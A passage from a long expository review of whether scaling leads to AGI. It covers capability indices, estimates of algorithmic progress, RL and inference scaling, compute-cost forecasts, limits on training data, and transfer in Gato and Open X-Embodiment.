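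GPT-4 scored 125.8 on this scale in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 12 points a year. To illustrate what a few points mean, Epoch lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8 and GPT-5 mini at just under 142. GPT-5 nano solved 8 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, and GPT-5 mini solved 19 per cent. Because the units are arbitrary, GPT-6 Astra's score being a third higher than GPT-4's does not mean it is a third more capable.

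Differences of a point or two mean little because the scores change whenever Epoch updates the index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 scored 166, tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place. All three companies released new flagship models in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

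A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee gives Astra 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, where it trails Fable 5.1 by three points. A single score describes people even less well. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than guessing on advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking of people and models can be right for both kinds of question. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

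These figures show substantial progress, but they don't show what caused it. Epoch lists models by their reasoning setting, such as "medium" or "high", so a higher value may partly reflect more time spent on each question.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much compute they save, so a 10x gain means getting the same result with a tenth of the compute.

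*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. Ho and colleagues took more than 200 test results from language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more over time. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, and Epoch AI gives a range of 5 to 14 months. Even so, Ho and colleagues concluded that growth in compute contributed more to the improvement than better methods did.

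Over the whole period, their estimate implies a gain of about 22,000x. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, reports a serious criticism, which is that the estimate relies on published models, and the models with the best methods usually had the largest budgets too. Whitfill tried to correct for this in a 2025 note and found that the true gain might be ten times smaller.

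In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han avoided the problem by training the missing combinations themselves. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. A recipe covers the architecture, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and settings such as how fast to adjust them. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest was that of OLMo-2, an open model. The oldest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to pick out text that improves a model.

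Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of the seven recipes and seven datasets on a budget of 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They also trained models with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP to see how performance grew with compute. They couldn't compare the models by loss because some text is easier to predict, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the 2019 baseline.

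At the largest budget, better data gave a gain of 12.0x and better recipes gave 3.7x. Neither gain comes from scale, because the comparison holds compute fixed. The data gain comes mostly from higher-quality text, not from larger datasets. A model trained efficiently with 10^19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 collection was large enough to supply them.

Multiplying the two gains would give 44x, but this is too high. When Patel and Han changed recipe and data together, they measured 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Part of what better data saves, better recipes save as well. (In test scores, as opposed to compute, the two effects mostly add up, and a simple sum explains 88 per cent of the variation. That figure rests on one training run for each combination.)

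The experiment's main weakness is its small size. Its largest budget is about a thirty-thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3, and Patel and Han expect the results to change with scale. Junk in the training text harms a small model more because the model has little capacity, whereas a large one can take in the junk and still learn from the rest. Strict filtering may even harm a large model by leaving so little text that it has to be trained on the same pages dozens of times. Better recipes should matter more at large scale, because much of the research behind them went into keeping huge training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, and small runs rarely have those problems.

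The choice of tests also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on OpenWebText on tests written in ordinary web English. They might well have done better on programming tests. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is good evidence that data quality mattered a great deal for small models, but much weaker evidence about the largest ones.

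How much of the progress is credited to scale depends heavily on the estimated gain from methods. The table varies only that gain and keeps growth from hardware and investment at 3.75x a year, the figure Genewein and colleagues used for effective compute. The table's interval comes from another estimate by Ho and colleagues, which Patel and Han quote, of 3x a year with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5x to 64x.

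| Estimate | Yearly gain from methods and data | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, low end | 1.5x | 23% |
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | 25% |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 3x | 45% |
| Ho and colleagues, high end | 64x | 76% |

So the evidence is compatible with scale having contributed either one quarter or three quarters of the growth in effective compute. This is not the same as its share of the growth in ability.

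### Some methods help only at large scale

More data would narrow this range, but it wouldn't produce one correct answer. Gundlach and colleagues found out why when they tried to reproduce the 22,000x gain. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models became. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10x. Others, which they estimated from published work, multiplied that by less than 10, for a total below 100x.

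Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Before 2017, the usual choice was the LSTM, a network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can access all the earlier tokens directly. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. Its advantage was modest in small models but enormous when they extrapolated the curves to 2023 compute budgets. Including this advantage, they could account for 6,930x of the 22,000x gain.

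A made-up example shows how this affects any attempt to divide the credit. Suppose a new architecture gives a 10x gain at 10^19 FLOP and a 100x gain at 10^23 FLOP, and a laboratory moves from the old architecture at the lower budget to the new one at the higher budget. The old architecture would have needed 10^25 FLOP to get the same result, so the total improvement is a factor of a million, or six powers of ten.

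If the laboratory raises its budget first, compute contributes four powers of ten and the architecture then contributes two. If it changes the architecture first, the architecture contributes one and compute then contributes five. Scale gets 67 per cent of the credit in the first case and 83 per cent in the second, although the laboratory starts and finishes in the same place. Both figures are correct, because one of the six powers of ten depends on both changes and there is no fact about which of them caused it.

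This also means that small experiments such as Patel and Han's will miss some of what research contributed. But progress on small models can be fast. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the subject of *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, contestants train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss on eight chips, as fast as they can. The record fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes the following year. The contest leaves out any improvement that helps only at scale, and some entries exploit quirks of the benchmark. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this kind of tuning always reaches a limit, because it suits one set-up and has to start again when the hardware or model size changes. If so, a rapid series of records on one task is a poor guide to how fast methods improve in general.

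### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two OpenAI releases come close to a full-size experiment on how much progress is due to scale. GPT-4.5, then the company's largest model, came out in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, said its pretraining used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. GPT-5 followed in August. In September, Epoch argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less total compute. By then, RL on a smaller model yielded more improvement per dollar than pretraining a bigger one.

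GPT-5 was nevertheless clearly better than GPT-4.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 71.4 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and that GPT-5 scored 85.7 per cent. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 scored 77.8 per cent, so roughly half of the gain depended on letting the model think for longer.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.5 shows an even sharper contrast with o3-mini, a small model that had gone through heavy RL. On AIME, an American mathematics contest, GPT-4.5 solved 36.7 per cent of the problems and o3-mini 87.3 per cent. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-4.5 got 62.5 per cent right and o3-mini only 15 per cent. Averaging the two tests would hide this difference. Pretraining on a larger scale had apparently improved knowledge, and RL had improved skill at long calculations.

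Epoch's claim that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 is an estimate, because OpenAI has not published either figure. The comparison is also imperfect because OpenAI had several more months to improve its data and methods before GPT-5. Scaling pretraining still worked, since GPT-4.5 beat its smaller predecessor, GPT-4o, on all these tests. But if Epoch is right, OpenAI got a better model from less training compute by changing how it spent that compute, which makes total compute a poor measure of how close a model is to AGI. Epoch also forecast in its title that the saving would be temporary, because the new methods would themselves soon use enormous amounts of compute.

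### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Patel and Han's results cover pretraining only, and they say that many of the gains of the past two years came from RL instead. RL is a change of method, but once a laboratory has adopted it, it too improves with compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues measured how in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They tracked the share of unseen problems a model could solve as RL went on, and fitted this curve:

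R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share the model solves before RL, C is the compute spent so far, and A is the ceiling that the share approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30 per cent with a ceiling of 60 per cent, M is 10,000 hours and B is 1. It reaches 45 per cent after 10,000 hours, 52.5 per cent after 30,000 and 57 per cent after 90,000. By then, each tripling of compute brings less than the one before. Near the middle of the curve, though, each tripling brings almost the same gain, and Amodei may have had this part in mind when he described log-linear progress in RL.

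Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 hours, and the second half followed it closely. Similar regularity made people trust scaling laws for pretraining.

In the study, some RL recipes had lower performance ceilings than others, and no amount of extra compute could have made up the difference. Other changes affected only how quickly a model approached its ceiling. Scale could also raise the ceiling, since a larger model reached a higher level than a small one trained in the same way. These results give both camps some support, but they are evidence against the strict claim that resources can replace better methods.

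Models have also improved by using more compute at inference. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering, and its scores rose steadily as it spent longer on a problem. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt each, and 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. It reached 93 per cent with 1,000 attempts and a separate scoring program to choose among them. This last gain also has mixed causes, since OpenAI added both more attempts and a better way of choosing.

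Extra attempts are only as useful as the means of recognising a good one. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of 64 tries succeeds is 96 per cent. When the attempts are proofs, a proof-checking program can pick out a correct one. Business plans have no such check, so someone would have to read all 64 to choose the best.

RL and longer reasoning count against the 2020 version of the scaling claim, in which progress required only bigger networks and more varied data. GPT-4.5 was a large step in that direction, but a far smaller model with RL easily beat it at mathematics. Nobody has trained a GPT-3-style model with the compute available in 2026, so no one can rule out that it would eventually have learned the same skills. A 2026 version of the claim already includes RL and longer reasoning, and they support it because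 extra compute still improves the models that use them. Branwen attributed to DeepMind the view that researchers must find each piece and scale then improves it, and this history fits that view better than Branwen's own.

### Altman on the next architecture

"I bet there is another new architecture to find," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2026. He thought it would bring as big a gain as the move from LSTMs to transformers. Marcus publicised the remark in March in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, and took it as an admission that scaling will not lead to AGI.

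Altman recommended the search for a new architecture as a research topic, but he did not call one a requirement for AGI. The remark appears to come from a talk he gave in February at TreeHacks, a student programming event at Stanford. He thought that current models were now clever enough to help with the research. He also told second-year students at the talk that they would graduate into a world with AGI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). By June he was saying that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided", The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reported, though he granted that the models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement.

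OpenAI is paying for both approaches. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reported that, the same month, it hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, away from Google to lead its research on architectures. Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and says that the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers", in a remark quoted by Transformer. That research may need the big computers. If the next architecture's advantage grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues describe for the transformer, it will look modest in small experiments, and a laboratory will have to train very large models to measure it.

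## Whether scaling can be carried far enough

The scaling argument's fourth premise is that developers can reach the scale AGI requires. That scale might cost more than the world can pay or need more text than people have written. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), Patel presents this dispute as a debate between an invented believer and sceptic. The sceptic objects that the internet is far too small to train an AGI. The believer replies that it would be astonishing if a bigger internet were all that was missing. Both could be right, because scaling could be sufficient in principle even if developers can't scale far enough in practice.

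### The cost of halving the loss

A developer with a fixed compute budget must divide it between a larger model and more text. Under the Chinchilla formula, with the best division, the size term and the data term both shrink as compute to the power of −*ab*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, the exponent is about −0.154, so halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 91 times the compute.

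An earlier formula, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted in 2020, gives a very different figure. In it, the whole loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, with no floor, so halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

The two figures differ mainly because they refer to different quantities. Of the 1.94 that the formula predicts for Chinchilla, 1.69 is the floor. Halving the remaining 0.25 lowers the total by only about 6 per cent, and no amount of scaling can halve the total. Small models are still far above the floor, so a curve without a floor fits their results quite well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published results and finds that nearly all studies that leave out the floor get an exponent of about 0.05.

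For large models, the Chinchilla formula is more pessimistic than the 2020 formula, even though its figure of 91 sounds more encouraging. The two curves are equally steep at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. At Chinchilla's training budget, which is roughly 3,000 times larger, total loss falls less than half as fast as the 2020 formula implies.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained all their models on the same number of tokens, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, and many of those models were very small. Kaplan's group concluded that with ten times as much compute, a model should be 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's group found that model size and training text should grow by about the same factor, which makes the supply of text a much more serious constraint.

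Neither formula reliably predicts loss at compute budgets far beyond the data it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to low-compute training runs and tested it on runs that used up to 50 times as much compute. The formula's predictions got worse as the gap widened. Estimates of the compute needed for AGI extend the curve by a factor of a million or more.

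### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws are much less impressive than their reputation suggests. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by Forethought, he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. By that measure, the 2020 fit implies that the compute a model needs rises as the 20th power of its accuracy, the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were clearly better than their predecessors, but each took about 70 times as much compute as the one before. Ord calls this "poor but predictable scaling". Progress looks impressive because companies have raised their spending so quickly.

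Ord argues that better methods don't solve the problem because they reduce the compute needed for a given result by a constant factor and leave the exponent unchanged. This is probably too strong, since transformers gained more from extra compute than LSTMs did in the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, so a new architecture can improve the exponent as well. Ord's measure of inaccuracy also includes the inherent unpredictability of text, which no model could eliminate.

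The main reply to the paradox is that a small fall in loss can make a model much more useful, and Ord accepts much of this reply. If usefulness rises fast enough with accuracy, each extra dollar of compute could even bring a larger return than the last. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a reason to expect this. Almost everyone is good at ordinary actions like picking up a mug, and people differ mostly in rare and unfamiliar decisions. One bad decision among millions can put someone in prison, so a tiny average improvement matters a great deal if it is concentrated in those rare decisions. OpenAI's figures fit this reply. Loss fell by only about a sixth between GPT-4 and the model that began to solve open mathematical problems, though RL and longer reasoning also helped.

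The reply explains why a company might sensibly pay 91 times as much for a 6 per cent fall in loss, but it doesn't show that such spending would produce AGI before the money runs out. Showing that requires an estimate of how much compute would be enough.

### Three estimates of how much would be enough

In a 2020 footnote, Branwen guessed from a few patchy benchmarks that GPT-3 made about twice as many errors as a person when predicting text. Branwen then used a curve like Kaplan's to estimate that halving those errors would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or roughly 7 × 10^29 FLOP. Branwen put the price at $10 trillion in 2020, falling to about $1 billion by 2038 as hardware and methods improved. If the largest training runs kept doubling in compute every 3.4 months, one would reach that size in 2027. Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible and doubted that the doubling would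 last.

This argument has not held up. Over the past decade, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues, and at that rate a 2.2-million-fold increase takes until about the end of 2030. The bigger problem is that people turned out to predict text worse than even a small GPT-3, so matching human error can't be what separates GPT-3 from AGI.

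Epoch used a different method, which it called the Direct Approach. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how long a model could write before an expert noticed that the author wasn't human. They assumed that a model indistinguishable from a competent person is at least as competent as that person.

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) uses a model's loss to estimate how many tokens it could write before a judge can tell it from a person. A perfect judge would know how likely the person and the model each are to choose every token. Each token the judge reads adds evidence, on average equal to L − E, the model's loss above the floor. By the paper's approximation, the judge reaches odds of 10 to 1 after about 2.3 / (L − E) tokens, which for Chinchilla is 2.3 / 0.25, or about 9 tokens. Human judges miss most of the evidence, so the paper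 multiplies this result by a "slowdown factor". With a factor of 53, Chinchilla could pass for a person for about 490 tokens.

A scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long. To last that long against the same judge, a model's loss must come within 0.022 of the floor, which takes about 4 × 10^30 FLOP under the Chinchilla formula. This estimate uses the factor of 53, which is poorly measured. It came from a poll inside Epoch, whereas Liu estimated a factor of between 5 and 14 from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was a machine. Lowering the factor from 53 to 10 raises the requirement about 50,000-fold, to about 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

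Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combined the method with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. It gave a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution, by 2030. Epoch warned that this was not its considered view. Convergence Analysis's *Now this is forecasting* tried other plausible settings and got a median date a few decades later. Liu used much the same mathematics but concluded that a scaled-up GPT able to write convincing papers would cost about 200 years of world GDP, so the first AGI would almost certainly be something else.

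Barnett and Besiroglu presented their figure as a soft upper bound, since a machine might do excellent science without writing like a scientist, just as a Go program can win without playing like a person. This caution is supported by the mathematical results of 2026, which came from models that developers had trained to solve problems as well as to imitate text. The method has a serious weakness as a precise estimate, because it requires the loss to come within 0.022 of a floor that moved by 0.13 when other researchers refitted the Chinchilla data. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* also objected that the floor belongs to one architecture and one body of text, and may have nothing to do with human reasoning.

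Patel's sceptic starts from an estimate that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 FLOP. That was a billion times the compute of the largest models of 2023, and the sceptic calculates that it would take 100,000 times more text than seemed to be available. The calculation relies on the Direct Approach's assumption about imitation, and also assumes that nearly all of the model's abilities must come from pretraining. The sceptic also says that nobody has shown that RL improves a model's underlying abilities. The believer expects RL to work once a model gets an answer right even one time in a hundred, because training can then reward that success. The believer's forecast has been much more accurate on mathematics and programming. Patel himself gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040.

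### What the estimates would cost

Epoch's model assumes that a dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2023. If hardware keeps improving by a factor of 1.5 each year, this figure gives a rough price for each estimate, before any savings from better methods.

| Estimate | Compute (FLOP) | Cost with 2023 hardware | Cost with 2032 hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen | 7 × 10^29 | $1.8 trillion | $45 billion |
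| Direct Approach, slowdown factor 53 | 4 × 10^30 | $10 trillion | $260 billion |
| Patel's sceptic | 10^35 | $250 quadrillion | $6.5 quadrillion |

Companies could conceivably pay the first two prices. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that money pays for serving customers, so a single training run gets only part of it. The last price is more than fifty times what the world economy produced in 2023, so if AGI takes 10^35 FLOP of pretraining, scaling is enough only in principle.

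### Chips, data centres and electricity

Scaling depends on the supply of chips as well as on money, and that supply is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs has. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Laboratories' use of computing power can grow faster than the supply for a while if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. But if their use quadrupled every year while the supply grew 2.5-fold, they would go from using a quarter of the total to using all of it in about three years. They also need chips to run their finished models, and Epoch estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

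The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of only 1.5 a year, so most of that growth has to come from buying more equipment. Electricity use also rises unless chips become more energy-efficient as quickly as capacity grows. Chips need fast memory as well, to supply them with a model's parameters, and a shortage of it would slow construction even if there were enough processors and power.

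Genewein and colleagues think growth could continue without a major obstacle until at least the end of the decade, citing investment in energy and in data centres that draw a gigawatt or more, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. They consider it equally possible that present methods will reach their natural limits by then. Either way, a few more years of growth would test the two lower estimates much better than the highest one.

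### The stock of human text

If model size and training text should grow at the same rate, compute that grows fourfold a year requires the amount of text to double each year, which is faster than people write it. One method in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper gives 26.5 trillion tokens as the best amount for a model with a trillion parameters, and 292 trillion for one with ten trillion. Another method gives about 1,400 trillion for the larger model.

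Patel's sceptic implies that there are only about 6 trillion tokens of high-quality text, since a training run of 10^35 FLOP would need about 100,000 times that at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The total depends heavily on how strictly a developer filters. Looser filtering admits more text, but models learn little from much of the extra. Developers can also repeat text, as DeepMind did on a small scale in 2022 when it trained Chinchilla on Wikipedia more than three times over. Commercial pressure makes the shortage worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that companies often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because it will be cheaper to run.

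Synthetic data, which models generate, can add to the supply of training data. A developer asks a model for new explanations, problems or programs, keeps the good ones and trains on them. The method depends on models being better at judging an answer than at producing one, as Patel's believer claims. If the judging is poor, the model is trained on its own mistakes. RL further reduces the need for human-written data, because the model generates its own attempts and people only have to supply tasks and a way of scoring the results.

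Both methods use extra compute to make up for scarce text. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, and generating one takes about 2. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each. It generates a million tokens for every correct solution, which takes as much compute as pretraining on about 330,000 tokens of human text. Each token of the correct solution therefore takes about 33 times as much compute as pretraining on a human-written token, not counting the compute needed to train on the solution. At a success rate of 90 per cent, generating the solution takes less compute than pretraining on the same amount of text.

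So RL is most efficient where a model already does well, and developers have to keep finding harder problems for the model to keep learning. At a success rate of one in a million, the same calculation makes RL about 330,000 times less efficient than training on human text. RL is even less efficient on tasks that take weeks, because every failed attempt is long. Where no program can score the result, developers have to pay people to judge it or rely on another model to do so, and progress is then limited by the supply of reliable judgements instead of human text.

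## The argument that one agent trained on many tasks is enough

Pooling data from many tasks would ease the shortage of data for any one of them if what an agent learns on one task helps it with the next, an effect researchers call transfer. If transfer were strong enough, an agent trained on enough tasks could pick up almost any new one quickly, and it would be hard to deny that such an agent was an AGI.

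DeepMind's Gato made this idea prominent in May 2022. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes a single network that uses the same parameters to play video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.

### How Gato works

Gato is a transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters, and it works much like a language model. Since language models predict tokens, Reed and colleagues had to turn everything else into a token sequence too:

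- Text becomes whole numbers from 0 to 31,999.
- An image becomes a row of small squares, 16 by 16 pixels each, and every square takes one place in the sequence.
- Button presses in a video game are already whole numbers, so they need little conversion.
- The positions and forces of a robot's joints vary continuously. Gato's software squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1, divides that range into 1,024 equal bins, and adds 32,000 to the bin number to keep these tokens apart from text. A squeezed value of 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

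The software then puts the tokens in order of time, first what the agent observed, then what it did, then what it observed next. The loss is

L = −Σ m_l · log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1))

Here s_l is the token at position l, and p is the probability the network assigns to it given all the earlier tokens. The factor m_l is 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 if it is an image or another observation. Gato therefore learns to predict text and actions, but not what it will observe next.

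Many tasks look alike at the start. For example, three coloured blocks in front of a robot arm don't show which one should be stacked on which. A prompt, usually part of a successful demonstration, shows Gato which task to do. Gato then receives the current observation and produces the tokens for one action. Software converts these into a button press or a joint movement, the environment responds, and the cycle repeats.

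Gato learned its control skills by imitating recordings rather than by trial and error. Most of the recordings came from agents that had each learned a single task through RL, so DeepMind needed hundreds of these specialist agents before it could train Gato.

Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where 0 matches an agent acting at random and 100 matches the expert Gato had imitated. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of its 604 tasks.

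### De Freitas and Marcus

Nando de Freitas, one of the researchers behind Gato, drew this conclusion from it in a Twitter thread that The Next Web reprinted in full: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the same message, he wrote that models still had to become bigger, safer, more efficient and faster. They also needed "smarter memory", more modalities (kinds of input and output) and "innovative data", and had to learn from both recordings and live experience. He called these "scaling challenges" and said that solving them would deliver AGI.

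So de Freitas was not claiming that a larger Gato would be an AGI. He said that research on these problems was needed and gave the example of S4, a way of handling long sequences that differs from the transformer. Fixed-recipe scaling would not allow such a change of architecture. His claim fits the last-ingredient reading, though his list of missing ingredients is very broad, since "innovative data" could include almost any future way of training an agent. He did rule out a need for philosophy about symbols, because he said big networks could create and manipulate symbols themselves.

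In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus replied that success on a few problems doesn't guarantee that the same strategy will solve all problems. He granted that de Freitas knew size alone would not be enough. But the improvements de Freitas listed were nearly all technical aids for handling more data, and Marcus thought that AI research also had to draw on how people reason and acquire concepts. Gato's output mixed impressive answers with mistakes that would have led Marcus to take a child to a neurologist. He also quoted DeepMind's Murray Shanahan, who saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation.

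The Next Web compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. The comparison suggests testing whether having learned 600 tasks helps Gato with a new one.

Put as an argument, the generalist claim has three premises:

1. One network can hold a very large number of different skills.
2. Learning some tasks makes other tasks easier to learn.
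3. After enough tasks, an agent can learn nearly any new one from little data.

Gato's headline result is evidence only for the first.

### Holding many skills is the easy part

Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues built JAT, an open counterpart to Gato, in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024). JAT is about a sixth of Gato's size and took nine days to train on eight GPUs. They tested it on its training tasks and compared its scores with those of the experts it had imitated.

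| Group of tasks | Share of expert score |
|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 99.0% |
| MuJoCo (moving simulated bodies) | 84.8% |
| Meta-World (using a simulated robot arm) | 65.5% |
| Atari (57 video games) | 14.1% |

One small network can learn many skills, though its performance varies widely between them. JAT failed completely at some robot-arm tasks, such as basketball, perhaps because it had no prompt to indicate which task it was doing. It also wrote poorly, continuing "My favorite book is" with "a book by the author of the book".

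An agent's percentage of the expert score also depends on how good the expert is. In the Atari game Asterix, JAT's expert averaged about 3,700 points, while the best specialist that Gallouédec and colleagues cite reached 999,153. An agent that matched JAT's expert would have less than half a per cent of the specialist's score.

A larger network helps with the unevenness. Reed and colleagues trained Gato at three sizes, and the larger versions did better after training on the same amount of data. These results don't suggest a limit on how many skills a network can learn, but a network that has learned every skill in its training data may still be useless for other tasks.

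### What Gato's training did for new tasks

Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of training to test whether training on the others would help Gato learn them. Ideally, Gato would have learned each one from demonstrations in its prompt, but the demonstrations were too long to fit. The researchers had to fine-tune it instead, which means continuing to train a network on a small set of new examples. This limit may be one reason de Freitas wanted better memory.

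*A Generalist Agent* compares a smaller, fine-tuned version of Gato with three other networks. One was pretrained only on tasks from the same domain as the new task, such as other Atari games. Another was pretrained only on text and images, and the third had no pretraining.

In two of the tasks, swinging a pole upright on a cart and assembling an object with a simulated arm, the network trained on everything did best, followed by the one trained on data from the same domain. Training on text and images alone didn't help with the pole, and it made the assembly task harder to learn, an effect researchers call negative transfer.

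The results differed for a task of collecting apples in a three-dimensional world. Earlier training on data from the same domain already brought the network close to the maximum score, so adding other data had no visible benefit. Training on text and images alone did help here, probably because the scenes look fairly natural. Earlier training did not help in the last task, the Atari game Boxing, where the network that started from scratch seemed to do better than the others. Reed and colleagues suspect this is because the game looks too different from the other data.

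Gato did much better on a real robot arm. In its training data, robot arms only stacked a red block on a blue one. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, whereas a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. The earlier training clearly helped a lot, but the two tasks are nearly the same.

These results show that transfer occurs but depends heavily on how similar the tasks are. This weakens the inference from 604 tasks to nearly all tasks, because an AGI would have to handle work unlike anything it was trained on. Two years after Gato, Gallouédec and colleagues knew of no work that demonstrated transfer from one domain to another. Gato's better result with the pole may be an exception, although its other training data included many simulated bodies.

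### Transfer between robots

Robotics is a good test of the idea because robot data are scarce and laboratories use different machines. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. They used data from nine kinds of robot arm to train two networks, one with 35 million parameters and one with 55 billion that had already been trained on text and images from the web. The larger network outputs movements as a string of numbers, in the same way that it outputs text.

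Pooling data from different robots helped where data were scarce. The small network beat the original laboratories' own systems on four of five small datasets, and its average success rate was 50 per cent higher. But where a robot already had plenty of data, the small network did worse than one trained for that robot alone, apparently because it was too small to learn from all the data. In one case it succeeded 73 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for the network trained on that robot. The large network avoided most of this loss.

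O'Neill and colleagues then gave a Google robot tasks that were missing from its own data but present in recordings of a different robot, the WidowX. A separate test used unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and places.

| Network | Training data | Skills recorded only on the other robot | Unfamiliar objects and places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 billion parameters | Google robot and web | 27.3% | 62% |
| 55 billion | Nine robots and web | 75.8% | 61% |
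| 55 billion | The same without the main WidowX dataset | 42.8% | 54% |
| 5 billion | Nine robots and web | 44.4% | 52% |
| 5 billion | Nine robots, no web data | 0% | 1% |

Data from other robots nearly tripled success on the missing skills, and much of the gain disappeared without the WidowX recordings. So a skill can transfer from one robot to another. But somebody had still demonstrated the skill, and O'Neill and colleagues did not test robots that were absent from the training data.

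Pooling robot data did not help with unfamiliar objects and places. The ability to handle those came from web data, without which the smaller of the two large networks could do almost nothing. The breadth of human text and images mattered most, so the result supports large-scale pretraining at least as much as it supports training one agent on many robot tasks.

### New places and new tasks

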